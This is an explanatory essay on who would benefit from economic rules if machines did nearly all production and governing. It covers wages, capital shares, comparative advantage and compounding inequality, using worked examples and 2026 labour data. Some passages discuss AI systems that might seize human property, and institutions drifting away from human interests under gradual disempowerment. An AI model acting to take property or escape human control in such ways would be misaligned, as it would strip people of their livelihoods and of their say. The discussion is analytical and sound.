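# Will people still benefit from economic rules when production and government are automated?

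## How economic rules benefit people today

Economic rules are the laws and institutions that determine who receives what an economy produces: property law, contract law, company law, taxes and public benefits. In modern economies, most of what is produced eventually goes to people under these rules. Employment contracts oblige firms to pay their staff, and company law entitles shareholders to part of the profit. Governments tax wages and profits and use some of the money to support pensioners, patients and children. A beneficiary of a rule is anyone who receives income, goods or protection under it, including people who have no say in it, such as an infant who inherits a house.

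Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules when people did the work and ran the government. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers now ask what would happen to the rules if machines did almost all the work and much of the governing. Perhaps little would change, since a share pays the same dividend whether people or robots staff the factory. But people may honour one another's claims partly because they need one another's work, and a machine economy would remove that reason.

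### The four routes

A person can gain from production through wages, income from property, public transfers, and goods that become cheaper or better. In a hypothetical but ordinary household, a nurse and a delivery driver live with their young child and the driver's retired mother. The couple earn $80,000 a year, and their savings and pension accounts yield another $5,000 in interest and dividends. The grandmother's state pension and an allowance for the child bring in $15,000. The family pays $20,000 of this $100,000 in tax and has $80,000 left to spend.

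When goods get cheaper, people gain even if their income stays the same. Suppose that a quarter of the family's spending, $20,000, goes on things whose price halves because machines now make them. The family can then buy the same things for $10,000 and has $10,000 left over. Gains of this kind can exceed what the owners of a new technology earn. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives railways as an example: most of the growth they made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains now carried cheaply, and much less went to the engineers and owners.

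Rules matter to this route too, because a fall in costs reaches buyers only if sellers have to compete for them. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) observes in *AI and the Economy* that once a developer has trained a model, serving another user costs very little, which should favour low prices. But the same economies of scale may leave a few dominant firms, which would be under less pressure to pass the saving on.

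Without wages, the family would have $20,000 left, even if the state stopped taxing it. To regain its old standard of living through one change alone, it would need thirteen times as much property income ($65,000), five times as much in transfers ($75,000), or a three-quarters fall in the price of everything it buys. This rough calculation makes relying on transfers look easier than it would be, because taxes on wages pay for a good part of them.

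Real households rely on wages in much the same way. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), labour income makes up most of the average US household's income before means-tested benefits and taxes, in every fifth of the distribution. Other sources matter more for the poorest and richest households. For the poorest fifth, public health insurance for people on low incomes and their children was worth 48 percent of income before means-tested benefits and taxes in 2022, up from 9 percent in 1979. The richest 1 percent get a larger share of their income from capital than other groups do, so their income rises and falls with the markets.

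### Measuring who gets what

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of productive assets such as machines, buildings and patents. Trammell reports that the capital share in rich countries has historically moved between about 20 and 40 percent. The American labour share has been around 60 percent for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

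Some recent figures show a larger share of income going to capital. Trammell cites a capital share of up to 44 percent in American business outside farming, though he adds that the share for the whole economy is lower and flatter. Worldwide, labour received 52.3 percent of income in 2024, according to a figure from the International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work, reported in Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. Labour's share has fallen gradually and is still far from zero. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reports the agency's finding that labour income had risen 53 percent, five percentage points less than productivity.

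A high capital share need not mean inequality. If everyone owned an equal slice of every firm, incomes would be equal even if all national income went to capital. So it matters how unevenly people own things. The usual measure of unevenness is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For income, it is the average gap between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income. Trammell gives 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, which means the average gap between two people is 84 percent of the mean income. For American wealth he gives 0.75, an average gap of one and a half times the mean. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. For comparison, the highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

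Income is spread much more evenly than wealth, mainly because of wages. If wages dwindled and nothing else changed, the distribution of income would come to resemble that of wealth.

### What it would mean to automate production and government

Full automation of production means that machines can do every paid task, including physical ones, at least as well and as cheaply as people. This is more than many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which often covers only mental work. Trammell uses "full automation" for a world where capital is abundant and every good has a machine-made version or a close substitute. People there might still hold jobs, perhaps even at high wages. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* starts from a stronger premise, called labour-replacing AI, in which human work has almost no market value in the vast majority of tasks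 that now earn a wage. Wages can differ between these two cases because a machine that can do a job caps what an employer will pay a person to do it, and that cap may be high or low depending on what the machine costs to run.

"Automation of governance" is vaguer still, because governing includes applying rules to cases, making the rules, and enforcing them. In the case of the household's child allowance above, a program applies a rule when it reads the couple's payroll record, compares it with an income limit, and pays or refuses the money. Much of that work is already arithmetic. The Congressional Budget Office notes that eligibility for American means-tested benefits depends mainly on whether income falls below a threshold. AI systems would be making the rules if they set the allowance and the tax that pays for it, instead of a legislature that voters can dismiss. Arguably the same would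 be true if legislators still voted but only approved drafts they could not judge. Bailiffs, police and soldiers enforce the rules, and Trammell raises the worry that a ruling elite with a robotic army could put down a revolt without needing anyone's support.

A government can automate how its decisions are carried out while people still make them. A country could automate every benefits office while its citizens still voted on the level of benefits. Another could keep an all-human cabinet but automate its policing, and its people might be worse off than the first country's because no officer would be left who could refuse an order. A family that loses its allowance to a faulty program still has a legal right to the money and, with luck, someone to appeal to, but it would have neither if an automated legislature repealed the allowance.

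### Living standard, share and control

Humans "doing well" in such a world could mean living well in absolute terms, holding a large share of total wealth, or having a lot of control over the rules. Their living standards can improve even as their share of wealth and their control over the rules shrink.

American incomes show part of that pattern. The Congressional Budget Office found that average income, adjusted for inflation, grew in each fifth of the income distribution from 1979 to 2022. Over the same years, the poorest fifth's share of income before means-tested benefits and taxes fell from 5 to 4 percent, while the top 1 percent's share doubled from 9 to 18 percent.

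Suppose the same family now lives under full automation. The state pays it a dividend that lets it spend $160,000 a year, twice what it spent before, and its savings have also doubled. The country's total income and wealth have grown twentyfold. Parliament has handed the setting of the dividend to an automated agency that voters cannot overrule. The family lives better than it ever did, but its share of the country's income and wealth is a tenth of what it was, and it has lost its say over the dividend it depends on.

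Someone who cares only about comfort could call this a success, but the family's comfort then depends on a decision it cannot influence. Some goods, such as land and perhaps political influence, also go to whoever can bid most. The family's share and control therefore affect how long its higher living standard would last, whether or not they matter for their own sake.

### Early statements and present positions

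The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on "multipolar" scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. He compares workers with horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. In a passage reprinted by the blog Afflictor, Bostrom writes that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. By the same logic, human wages would fall to roughly the price of a machine that does the same job, which might be too little to live on.

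Unlike horses, people can own capital. In Bostrom's scenario, capital earns all of the income, which makes its owners very rich and leaves everyone else dependent on charity or redistribution. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17* list his conditions for this scenario: cheap substitutes for human labour arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights are strongly protected. The property condition matters a great deal, because without it the owners would keep their wealth only as long as those able to take it chose not to.

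Bostrom thought that even with secure property, most humans might live poorly on savings or state subsidies if the population, including digital minds, grew until resources ran short. He called such people "idle rentiers" (a rentier lives on income from assets). The companion notes *Superintelligence 18* call this outcome possible but not especially likely, because people with some investments should do quite well unless others steal their property or trick them out of much of it.

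Two years later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, took the scenario further in *Ascended Economy?* on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a maker of car batteries that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses better. Each step raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, whose batteries now power trucks that supply other automated companies, and no humans remain in the chain. Alexander doubts that this could happen on purpose, because the earliest firms must sell to people, later firms sell to those firms, and humans should be the "stockholders of last resort" if ownership is traced back far enough. But he says he is unsure of this argument. A closed loop could form by accident, for instance between a firm that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses mining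 robots to dig up steel. Or each of a hundred layers of companies could depart slightly from the goals of the layer below it, until the last has almost nothing to do with what humans want.

Four positions now divide the debate. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks markets will keep paying people, because smart machines will continue to complement some workers, who will grow rich and hire others. Trammell and Patel expect a few human owners to take most of the gains. Unless governments redistribute heavily, they expect nearly everything to end up with those who were richest at the start or their heirs. Guive Assadi argues in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, that property law will protect people who no longer work, because AI systems that own property would risk damaging capital markets in general if they seized what humans own. Kulveit and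 colleagues hold that institutions will stop serving people they do not need, since the need for human work and cooperation largely kept those institutions in line with human interests.

Some of these claims are compatible. Assadi could be right that human property stays safe, and Trammell and Patel could also be right that very few humans would hold much of it. Cowen's claim is harder to reconcile with that of Kulveit and colleagues, because they disagree about whether anyone will still need human work.

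## The case that markets will keep paying people

People could go on earning wages even if machines did every task better, as long as machine time stayed scarce. Falling prices would also help them, because their wages would buy more and buyers would have money left to spend on whatever people still provide. Those who trust markets to pass the gains on to people, such as Tyler Cowen, can therefore argue their case without relying on new taxes or benefits, provided some human work remains worth paying for.

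### Comparative advantage

Suppose a clinic has one nurse and one robot, each working eight hours a day. They write care plans and visit patients at home, and the robot is faster at both.

| | Care plans per hour | Home visits per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 60 | 3 |
| Nurse | 2 | 1 |

The clinic must make twelve visits a day. If the robot makes all of them, it spends four hours on visits and writes 240 plans in the other four. If the nurse makes eight of the visits, the robot spends an hour and twenty minutes on the remaining four and writes 400 plans. By freeing the robot's time, the nurse adds 160 plans to the day's output.

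Each of her visits frees 20 minutes of robot time, enough to write 20 plans, so the clinic gains if it pays her less than the value of 20 plans an hour. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in visits because she gives up only two plans to make a visit, while the robot gives up 20. In the early nineteenth century, David Ricardo applied the same reasoning to trade between countries.

So the nurse still has useful work even though the robot is better than her at every task. How much she can earn depends on the value of the robot's time, which is high here because the clinic has only one robot.

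### Where the savings go

In the earlier example, a family saved $10,000 a year when machines halved the price of a quarter of what it bought. It will probably spend that money on something else. *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), by the economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, explains how such spending creates jobs. Firms replace people with machines when this lowers costs, and lower costs tend to lower prices. Customers spend what they save, which creates jobs elsewhere, many of them in existing occupations. Forecasters who list only the jobs that machines will take leave out these new ones. Caselli and Manning admit that each step may not always lead to the next.

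The Baumol effect is the tendency of services that machines don't make more productive to become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. A barber cuts about as many heads of hair in a day as a century ago but earns far more, because barbershops have to match what other employers pay. Haircuts have therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods, and a larger part of people's spending can go to such services. Suppose households spend $50 of every $100 on manufactured goods and $50 on care, and automation cuts the price of the goods by 90 percent. If they buy twice as many goods as before, they spend $10 on them and have $90 left for care. Care's share of spending then rises from half to nine-tenths, even though the way it is provided hasn't changed.

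Part of this mechanism would fail under full automation, because no other employer would be bidding for the barber. His pay would depend entirely on how much customers wanted a human to cut their hair. Some might want that a great deal. Similarly, parents may prefer a human teacher for their children, and concertgoers may want to watch a person play the violin even if a machine could play it flawlessly.

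Demand for services that people want from a human is probably the best ground for optimism about wages, because building more machines doesn't increase the supply of those services. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. It then automates everything except these services and grows twentyfold to 2,000, and people spend 10 percent of their income on them. The labour share has fallen from 60 percent to 10, but total wages have risen from 60 to 200. Wages would keep growing with the economy as long as people kept spending that 10 percent.

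### When technology must raise wages

Caselli and Manning also wanted to know when new technology must raise wages, whatever form it takes. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that competition keeps prices equal to costs, and that the interest rate stays put. With one good and one kind of worker, the wage bill is then whatever remains after firms have paid for materials and machines:

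total wages = output − materials − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × value of machines

Suppose output is worth 100 after subtracting the cost of materials, with 40 going to the owners of the machines and 60 to the workers. A new technique raises output to 110 with the same workers and machines. The owners still get 40, because a rival would supply the same machines for 40 if they asked for more. The remaining 70 goes to wages. Firms may then add machines, but the owners of each new machine receive only what it adds to output, so the workers' pay doesn't fall.

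Real economies have many goods and many kinds of worker. For such economies, Caselli and Manning prove that better technology raises the average real wage if machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that they have become cheaper. Some workers, even a majority, can still lose. But at least one kind of worker must gain whatever happens to the price of machines, and everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations, because pay gaps between jobs then stay fixed and all wages rise together. Caselli and Manning are slightly more cautious in the abstract of the version published two years later (2019), where they call a fall in all wages "unlikely".

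The theorem is about the level of wages, so labour's share of income can still fall if the stock of machines grows enough. The theorem fails if new technology lets firms charge higher mark-ups, or if production comes to depend on something else in limited supply, such as a rare mineral, whose owners can then take the gains.

Full automation is a more serious exception. Workers gain in the model because their number is fixed while people can always make more machines. Caselli and Manning write that if firms could build robots identical to people, wages and all prices would fall to zero in the long run, in an economy of "total abundance". Their model compares settled states of the economy, so it doesn't show how people would live during the transition. The model does give good reason to expect higher average wages from ordinary technology, including AI that does only some jobs.

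### Albrecht's reply on the labour share

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would reduce labour's share of income to zero. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in January 2026 with *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an essay in his newsletter Economic Forces. He thinks the share could fall a long way, but that a fall to zero requires much stronger assumptions.

Albrecht begins with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for equipment. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, economists call capital and labour gross substitutes, and adding capital raises capital's share of income. Adding capital lowers that share when the elasticity is below 1, in which case the two are gross complements. Most estimates are well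 below 1, but Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will push the elasticity above 1 and that capital's share will then rise for a time.

That share could level off before it reached 100 percent. For labour's share to vanish, he argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people across the whole economy, or capital must grow without limit until wages are tiny by comparison. He considers perfect substitution extreme, because humans would then have no comparative advantage in anything. Most of his essay is about unlimited capital growth.

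People add capital only if it earns enough to compensate them for putting off consumption, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year after depreciation. Each extra machine normally earns a little less than the one before. Once the return falls to that minimum, people stop adding capital, and the shares of income going to capital and workers stabilize. Capital might then take 50 to 70 percent of income, compared with 30 to 40 percent historically, and workers would still earn the rest. Albrecht complains that Trammell and Patel skip this middle case, where the economy might stay for a long time even if the workers' share eventually fell to zero.

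Robots that build robots could keep returns high, as he acknowledges. But rapid progress makes machines obsolete. If an AI chip loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, a new chip must earn 33 percent of its price a year. For capital to grow without limit, returns must stay above that level however many chips already exist.

The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. A chip loses value mainly because next year's chip does more for the same money. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 40 percent a year, owners who spend the same amount on new chips each year will see their total computing power grow by about 40 percent a year, while the dollar value of their chips hardly changes. Machine work can therefore outgrow human work even if savers never increase their spending. Albrecht has a stronger argument that returns may fall because something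 else, such as land or energy, runs short. He admits that he has "no idea" what will eventually happen to the shares.

### The cost of replacing a person

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes what Albrecht doubts, that computing power grows without limit and that some finite amount of it can replace a person in any kind of work. For physical work, he counts the energy the machines use as well as the computing.

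Restrepo divides work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods, making decisions and policing, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, which he suggests includes the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows. In his model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back an ever larger stock of machines, but they may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans.

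Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, because only one of the two sides in Ricardo's example has to specialise. A partner with enough resources does both kinds of work, and its costs then set the prices. In the clinic, the robot also made some home visits, so the 20 minutes it needed for each one determined what a visit by the nurse was worth.

The same logic puts a ceiling on wages:

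highest hourly wage = computing needed to do an hour of the person's work × value of a unit of computing in other uses

Suppose it takes 1,000 units of computing to replace an interpreter for an hour, and each unit could produce 3 cents' worth of goods elsewhere. Her hour is then worth $30. If she asks for $35, her employer will use the machine. If she asks for $25, other employers will save money by hiring her and will bid her pay back up towards $30. People in supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than the value of the computing needed to replace them, because firms would automate the work if they had to pay more than that.

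The labour share then goes to zero without any fall in pay. Suppose one unit of computing could replace the entire human workforce and produce what that workforce earns. If the economy has one such unit alongside its workers, they receive half of all income. With nine units they receive 10 percent, and with ninety-nine units 1 percent, but their wages stay the same. Perfect substitution therefore does not make labour worthless, contrary to what Albrecht suggests. If a machine can do a job for 1 percent less, the worker can keep the job by accepting a 1 percent pay cut.

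Restrepo roughly compares the computing capacity of machines and people. The world's computers can together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and he cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. By that measure, the collapse of the labour share is some way off, though AI systems may need far less computing than a brain to do most jobs. In the very long run, Restrepo reports, computing might reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

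He is more optimistic about the level of wages. In his model, total wages are never lower than before AGI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce exactly as people did before, and earn their old wages. If they were producing less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, but competitive markets would already have made any such improvement. Their pay in the AI economy must therefore be at least as high as their old wages.

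This holds for workers as a group, but an individual worker's pay can still fall. An interpreter with a scarce skill might earn $80 an hour before machines can interpret, then $30 once they can do the last task she could move into. If computing is scarce, her pay falls gradually, because firms automate her tasks one by one as computing becomes affordable. If computing is plentiful and only a better algorithm is missing, her pay can fall suddenly when one is found.

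The argument also assumes that people and computing are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and data centres might outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand their supply, and that wages and income from land, combined, would rise in any case. But a family that owns no land would receive none of the income from land and would have to pay the higher rent.

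### When workers can be copied

Jan Kulveit, *Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, objects that comparative advantage stops mattering in practice once an employer can copy an AI worker at will. The clinic valued the nurse because it had only one robot, and each visit the robot made meant 20 fewer plans. If the clinic can start another robot whenever it likes, it loses no plans and pays only for the 20 minutes a robot needs for a visit. If a robot costs $60 an hour to run, that is $20, which is the most the nurse can earn for an hour's visit. If it costs 60 cents an hour, the most she can earn is 20 cents. The theory remains true, because visits are still her comparative advantage, but she cannot live on 20 cents an hour.

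Kulveit considers a case in which the price of human labour falls to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. Ordinary frictions could then reduce it to zero. A clinic that hired a nurse would have to train her, insure her and wait for her to read what the robots had exchanged in a second, and no clinic would do that to save 20 cents.

Restrepo's result that total wages do not fall appears to contradict this, but he measures wages by what they can buy. If robots that cost 60 cents an hour also grow the food and build the houses, 20 cents might buy as much as $20 did before. It would buy much less if food and housing still needed land and electricity that robot owners were also bidding for. The outcome therefore depends on whether the things people live on become cheap as fast as the machines that replace workers. It also depends on how much trouble it is to employ a human, which Restrepo's model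 leaves out.

Work that customers want from a human, or that the law reserves for one, is protected from competition with software that can be copied. If a constitution requires a human judge, a court cannot replace the judge with software, however cheap the software is. The judge's pay depends on what the state will spend on courts. The legal protection lasts only as long as lawmakers keep the requirement.

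Restrepo doubts that a preference for human workers will protect much paid work. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care available because it lacked "the human touch". He thinks enough computing can make up for whatever a machine lacks. In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham notes that over the last 200 years people gave up local tailors, musicians and furniture-makers for factory goods, recordings and television. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people chose recordings partly for their price, and someone with twenty times today's income might well hire a band instead.

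### Pay and jobs in 2026

Current figures come from an economy in which people still do nearly all the work, so they cannot show what full automation would do to wages. Restrepo, too, expects total wages to rise during a transition limited by computing power, and in Albrecht's middle case the labour share falls. The United States now has roughly this combination of rising pay and a falling labour share, which fits both accounts.

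According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in American businesses outside farming received a preliminary 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, their hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation, while their output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Small changes from one quarter to the next mean little. In September the bureau had put the second quarter at 52.8 percent, and only a later revision of the national accounts made 53.0 percent the record low. The decline also began long before generative AI. GDN Online, a news site, attributes it to weaker trade unions and the move of well-paid factory work abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently.

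Most evidence that AI is affecting jobs concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million Americans a month and ranked occupations by how much of their work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the top two fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the top group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers show no such gap, and overall employment in the sample rose about 6 percent.

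The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, with no sign that dismissals contributed. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do the work for them. In occupations where people use AI mainly to help them work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This gives some support to Cowen's view that AI will complement some workers, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if AI could do the work without their experience.

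David Deming of Harvard suspects that remote work, rather than AI, reduced junior hiring, which he says began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). Iscenko and Millet (2026) also consider the AI explanation flawed. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Employment in the most exposed fifth did worse by 18 percentage points. Allowing for remote work reduces the gap to 15 points. Allowing for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees reduces it to 9. Education might be the real cause, or AI might affect graduates more because it may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

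Figures for recent graduates are similarly ambiguous. Their unemployment rate is a little over 5 percent, and Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) notes that the gap between their rate and that of graduates of all ages seems to be widening. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This makes AI a less likely explanation for the general weakness.

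If Restrepo's ceiling, set by the cost of computing, already limited pay for junior programmers or customer-service agents, their salaries would fall towards the cost of the software. So far, payroll records show a change in how many young people are hired, but no comparable change in base pay.

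## The case that a few human owners will take most of the gains

Wages could hold up and still become a tiny part of total income, so it matters a great deal who owns the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (29 December 2025), Trammell and Patel try to work out who that would be. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a large war destroys fortunes. He argued that this happens because the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on what they save. Trammell and Patel think his argument is wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

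Their argument needs six premises:

1. Machines can replace people throughout production, so that almost all income goes to the owners of capital.
2. Ownership is very unequal when this happens.
3. Some people keep saving a larger part of their income than others, or keep earning higher returns.
4. No war, confiscation or spendthrift heir breaks up the large fortunes.
5. Governments do not redistribute heavily.
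6. Human property rights survive.

If all six premises hold, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the start or their heirs, and among them to those who save the most and invest for the long run. The essay argues for some of these premises and states others as conditions. It assumes the sixth without arguing for it, as Patel has said.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists the essay's implicit assumptions, which include that property rights survive and that humans, not AI systems, still own most capital. He finds a world that meets all these conditions absurd, but he grants that the conclusion follows from them and calls it "basic math". Economists therefore mostly dispute the first three premises and whether the result would be bad.

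### Why more capital has raised wages

A saver who buys more machines earns more, but if every saver does the same, the result depends on whether the new machines still need people. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer, so as hammers multiply, they become cheap to rent, while carpenters, now well equipped, become more valuable. Trammell and Patel also imagine a desert in which a few families own all the oases. A family that digs one more well earns more, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, and the families together earn less.

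The elasticity of substitution determines how far this goes. Economists often use a production function in which the elasticity has one fixed value:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with elasticity = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, each measured relative to its starting amount, and a is the capital share at the start. Suppose output starts at 100, with 40 going to owners and 60 to workers. The owners then quadruple the number of machines while the number of workers stays the same.

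| | Owners' income | Wages | Capital share | Income per machine (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 40% | 100 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 20 | 122 | 14% | 13 |
| Elasticity 2 | 112 | 84 | 57% | 70 |
| Perfect substitutes | 160 | 60 | 73% | 100 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have four times as many machines and half as much income, while wages double. The owners as a group cannot get further ahead of workers by saving more, because their saving mainly benefits workers. With an elasticity of 2, wages still rise, but the owners' income nearly triples. Income per machine then falls as machines multiply, but never below 40 percent of its starting value. Capital can grow without end only if that floor is higher than the return savers require, which is the point Albrecht raised against the essay. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the four-hundredth machine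 earns as much as the first, and wages do not change.

Trammell and Patel cite evidence that the elasticity has so far been below 1. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which would be odd if machines could already stand in for people. If a hundred workers and a thousand robots did the same job, for example, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better.

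Piketty's contrary evidence comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce relative to output. An elasticity below 1 predicts that capital's share of income would rise, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that capital and its share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and prices.

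All these estimates describe machines that need people to run them, so they are weak evidence about machines that do not. If anything, they make the essay's prediction more dramatic, because the lower the elasticity has been, the more capital accumulation has favoured workers and the more they stand to lose when that stops. The essay also concedes that the Baumol effect could increase the labour share if people remained a bottleneck for some important goods.

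### Who owns what

Two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects the distribution of income, because carrots generate so little income. Trammell and Patel use this example to explain why unequal ownership of capital has mattered less than one might expect, at least for incomes. It matters more as capital's share of income rises. If all Americans held their present wealth in the same index fund and capital's share rose to 100 percent, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the present figure for wealth. The wealth figure is uncertain. Trammell first cited 0.83, from a report that the bank UBS has since taken offline, and now thinks that figure may have been a mistake.

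Rich and poor people also own different things. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a house in Kansas City can't be used to make chips or robots. The land under it isn't worth much either. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land could become far more valuable if solar panels and robot factories ever covered much of the country, but that would probably take a long time, according to the essay.

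Company shares should do better than houses, and far fewer people own them in any quantity. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans held 54 percent of the public shares that households owned, and the poorer half held 1 percent. Income is less concentrated, with the highest-earning fifth of households collecting 52 percent of it in 2024, according to a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements. The Gini coefficient for public shares is above 0.9, and 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The forecast that shares will pay more and houses less is a judgement about which assets an automated economy needs, but ownership starts out very unequal even if that forecast is wrong.

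### How differences in saving compound

If someone lives entirely on capital, their wealth grows each year by the rate of return multiplied by the share of that return they reinvest. Suppose one group owns 90 percent of an economy's capital, another owns the remaining 10 percent, and both earn 30 percent a year. The richer group reinvests 90 percent of its income, so its capital grows by 27 percent a year, while the other group reinvests half and its capital grows by 15 percent.

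| | First group | Second group | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Capital after 20 years | 10,723 | 164 | 1.5% |
| Yearly spending at the start | 2.7 | 1.5 | 36% |
| Yearly spending after 20 years | 322 | 25 | 7% |

The second group's capital has grown about sixteenfold, but its share of the total has fallen from 10 percent to about 1.5. A 30 percent return seems implausible today, but Trammell and Patel expect interest rates under full automation to be many times higher than 5 percent. The high return makes the second group's share fall faster. At 5 percent, with the same habits, the group would still own 7 percent of the capital after 20 years. In today's economy it would also earn wages, which would rise as the first group acquired more machines.

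If both groups saved at the same rate and earned the same return, their shares would not change. Rudolf Laine, who wrote *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, expected roughly this. In Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, everyone would have AI investment advisers of about the same quality and so earn about the same return, and nobody could get ahead by founding a company because AI would do that too. Everyone would get richer at the same rate, so their ranking would not change. Laine later added that he worried less about inequality between people than about society losing its reasons to care about humans at all. Trammell and Patel agree that inequality would hold steady, perhaps at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, if saving, returns and tax rates were equal and there were no shocks, but they doubt that people will save equally.

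Studies have found that the rich save more, but the essay's argument does not depend on this continuing, because any lasting difference in saving rates is enough to make fortunes diverge. This weakens the claim that today's richest people will own the future, since the most patient savers may not be the richest. A person who reinvested all their returns would eventually overtake a billionaire who reinvested 90 percent. However, starting from $100,000 at a 30 percent return, this would take nearly 400 years, and the saver would have nothing to live on.

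Differences in attitudes to risk can concentrate wealth in a similar way. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake on each of a long series of bets to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. On an even-money bet that wins 60 percent of the time, the best stake is 20 percent of one's wealth. Over many rounds, people who stake half will probably lose nearly everything, even though every bet is in their favour, and people who stake 1 percent will fall behind those who stake 20 percent. Trammell and Patel report that if people save alike and can buy the same investments, those who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run.

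Bond and Kremens, in a draft of March 2026, instead distinguish capitalists from workers by their unequal access to saving. Patience does not help people who cannot buy a share of the machines. In the example above, a second group that could reinvest nothing would still have capital of 10 after 20 years, less than 0.1 percent of the total. If access is the main obstacle, giving people a way to invest could help them a lot. It would do less for people who can already invest but prefer to spend.

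### Investments that most people cannot buy

Unequal returns have nearly the same effect as unequal saving. If both groups reinvested 90 percent but the second earned 20 percent a year instead of 30, the second group's share would fall to about 2.5 percent in 20 years. Piketty found that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. Big investors can spread the cost of good managers over more money, and they hear about opportunities that small investors do not.

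Wealthy investors can also buy into young companies before the public can. New firms that grow very fast account for much of each year's growth, and most are still private at that stage, so the gains go to founders, early employees and private investors. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, mainly because technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value have become more important. If a company explains its technology to the public, competitors may copy it. If it doesn't, small investors will offer a poor price because they can't afford to investigate the technology themselves.

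AI companies fit the pattern. According to a column quoted by New Savanna (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have raised over $150 billion, mostly from venture capital, private equity and foreign sovereign wealth funds. Amazon, by contrast, sold shares to the public before most of its growth, so pension funds and retirement accounts shared in the gains.

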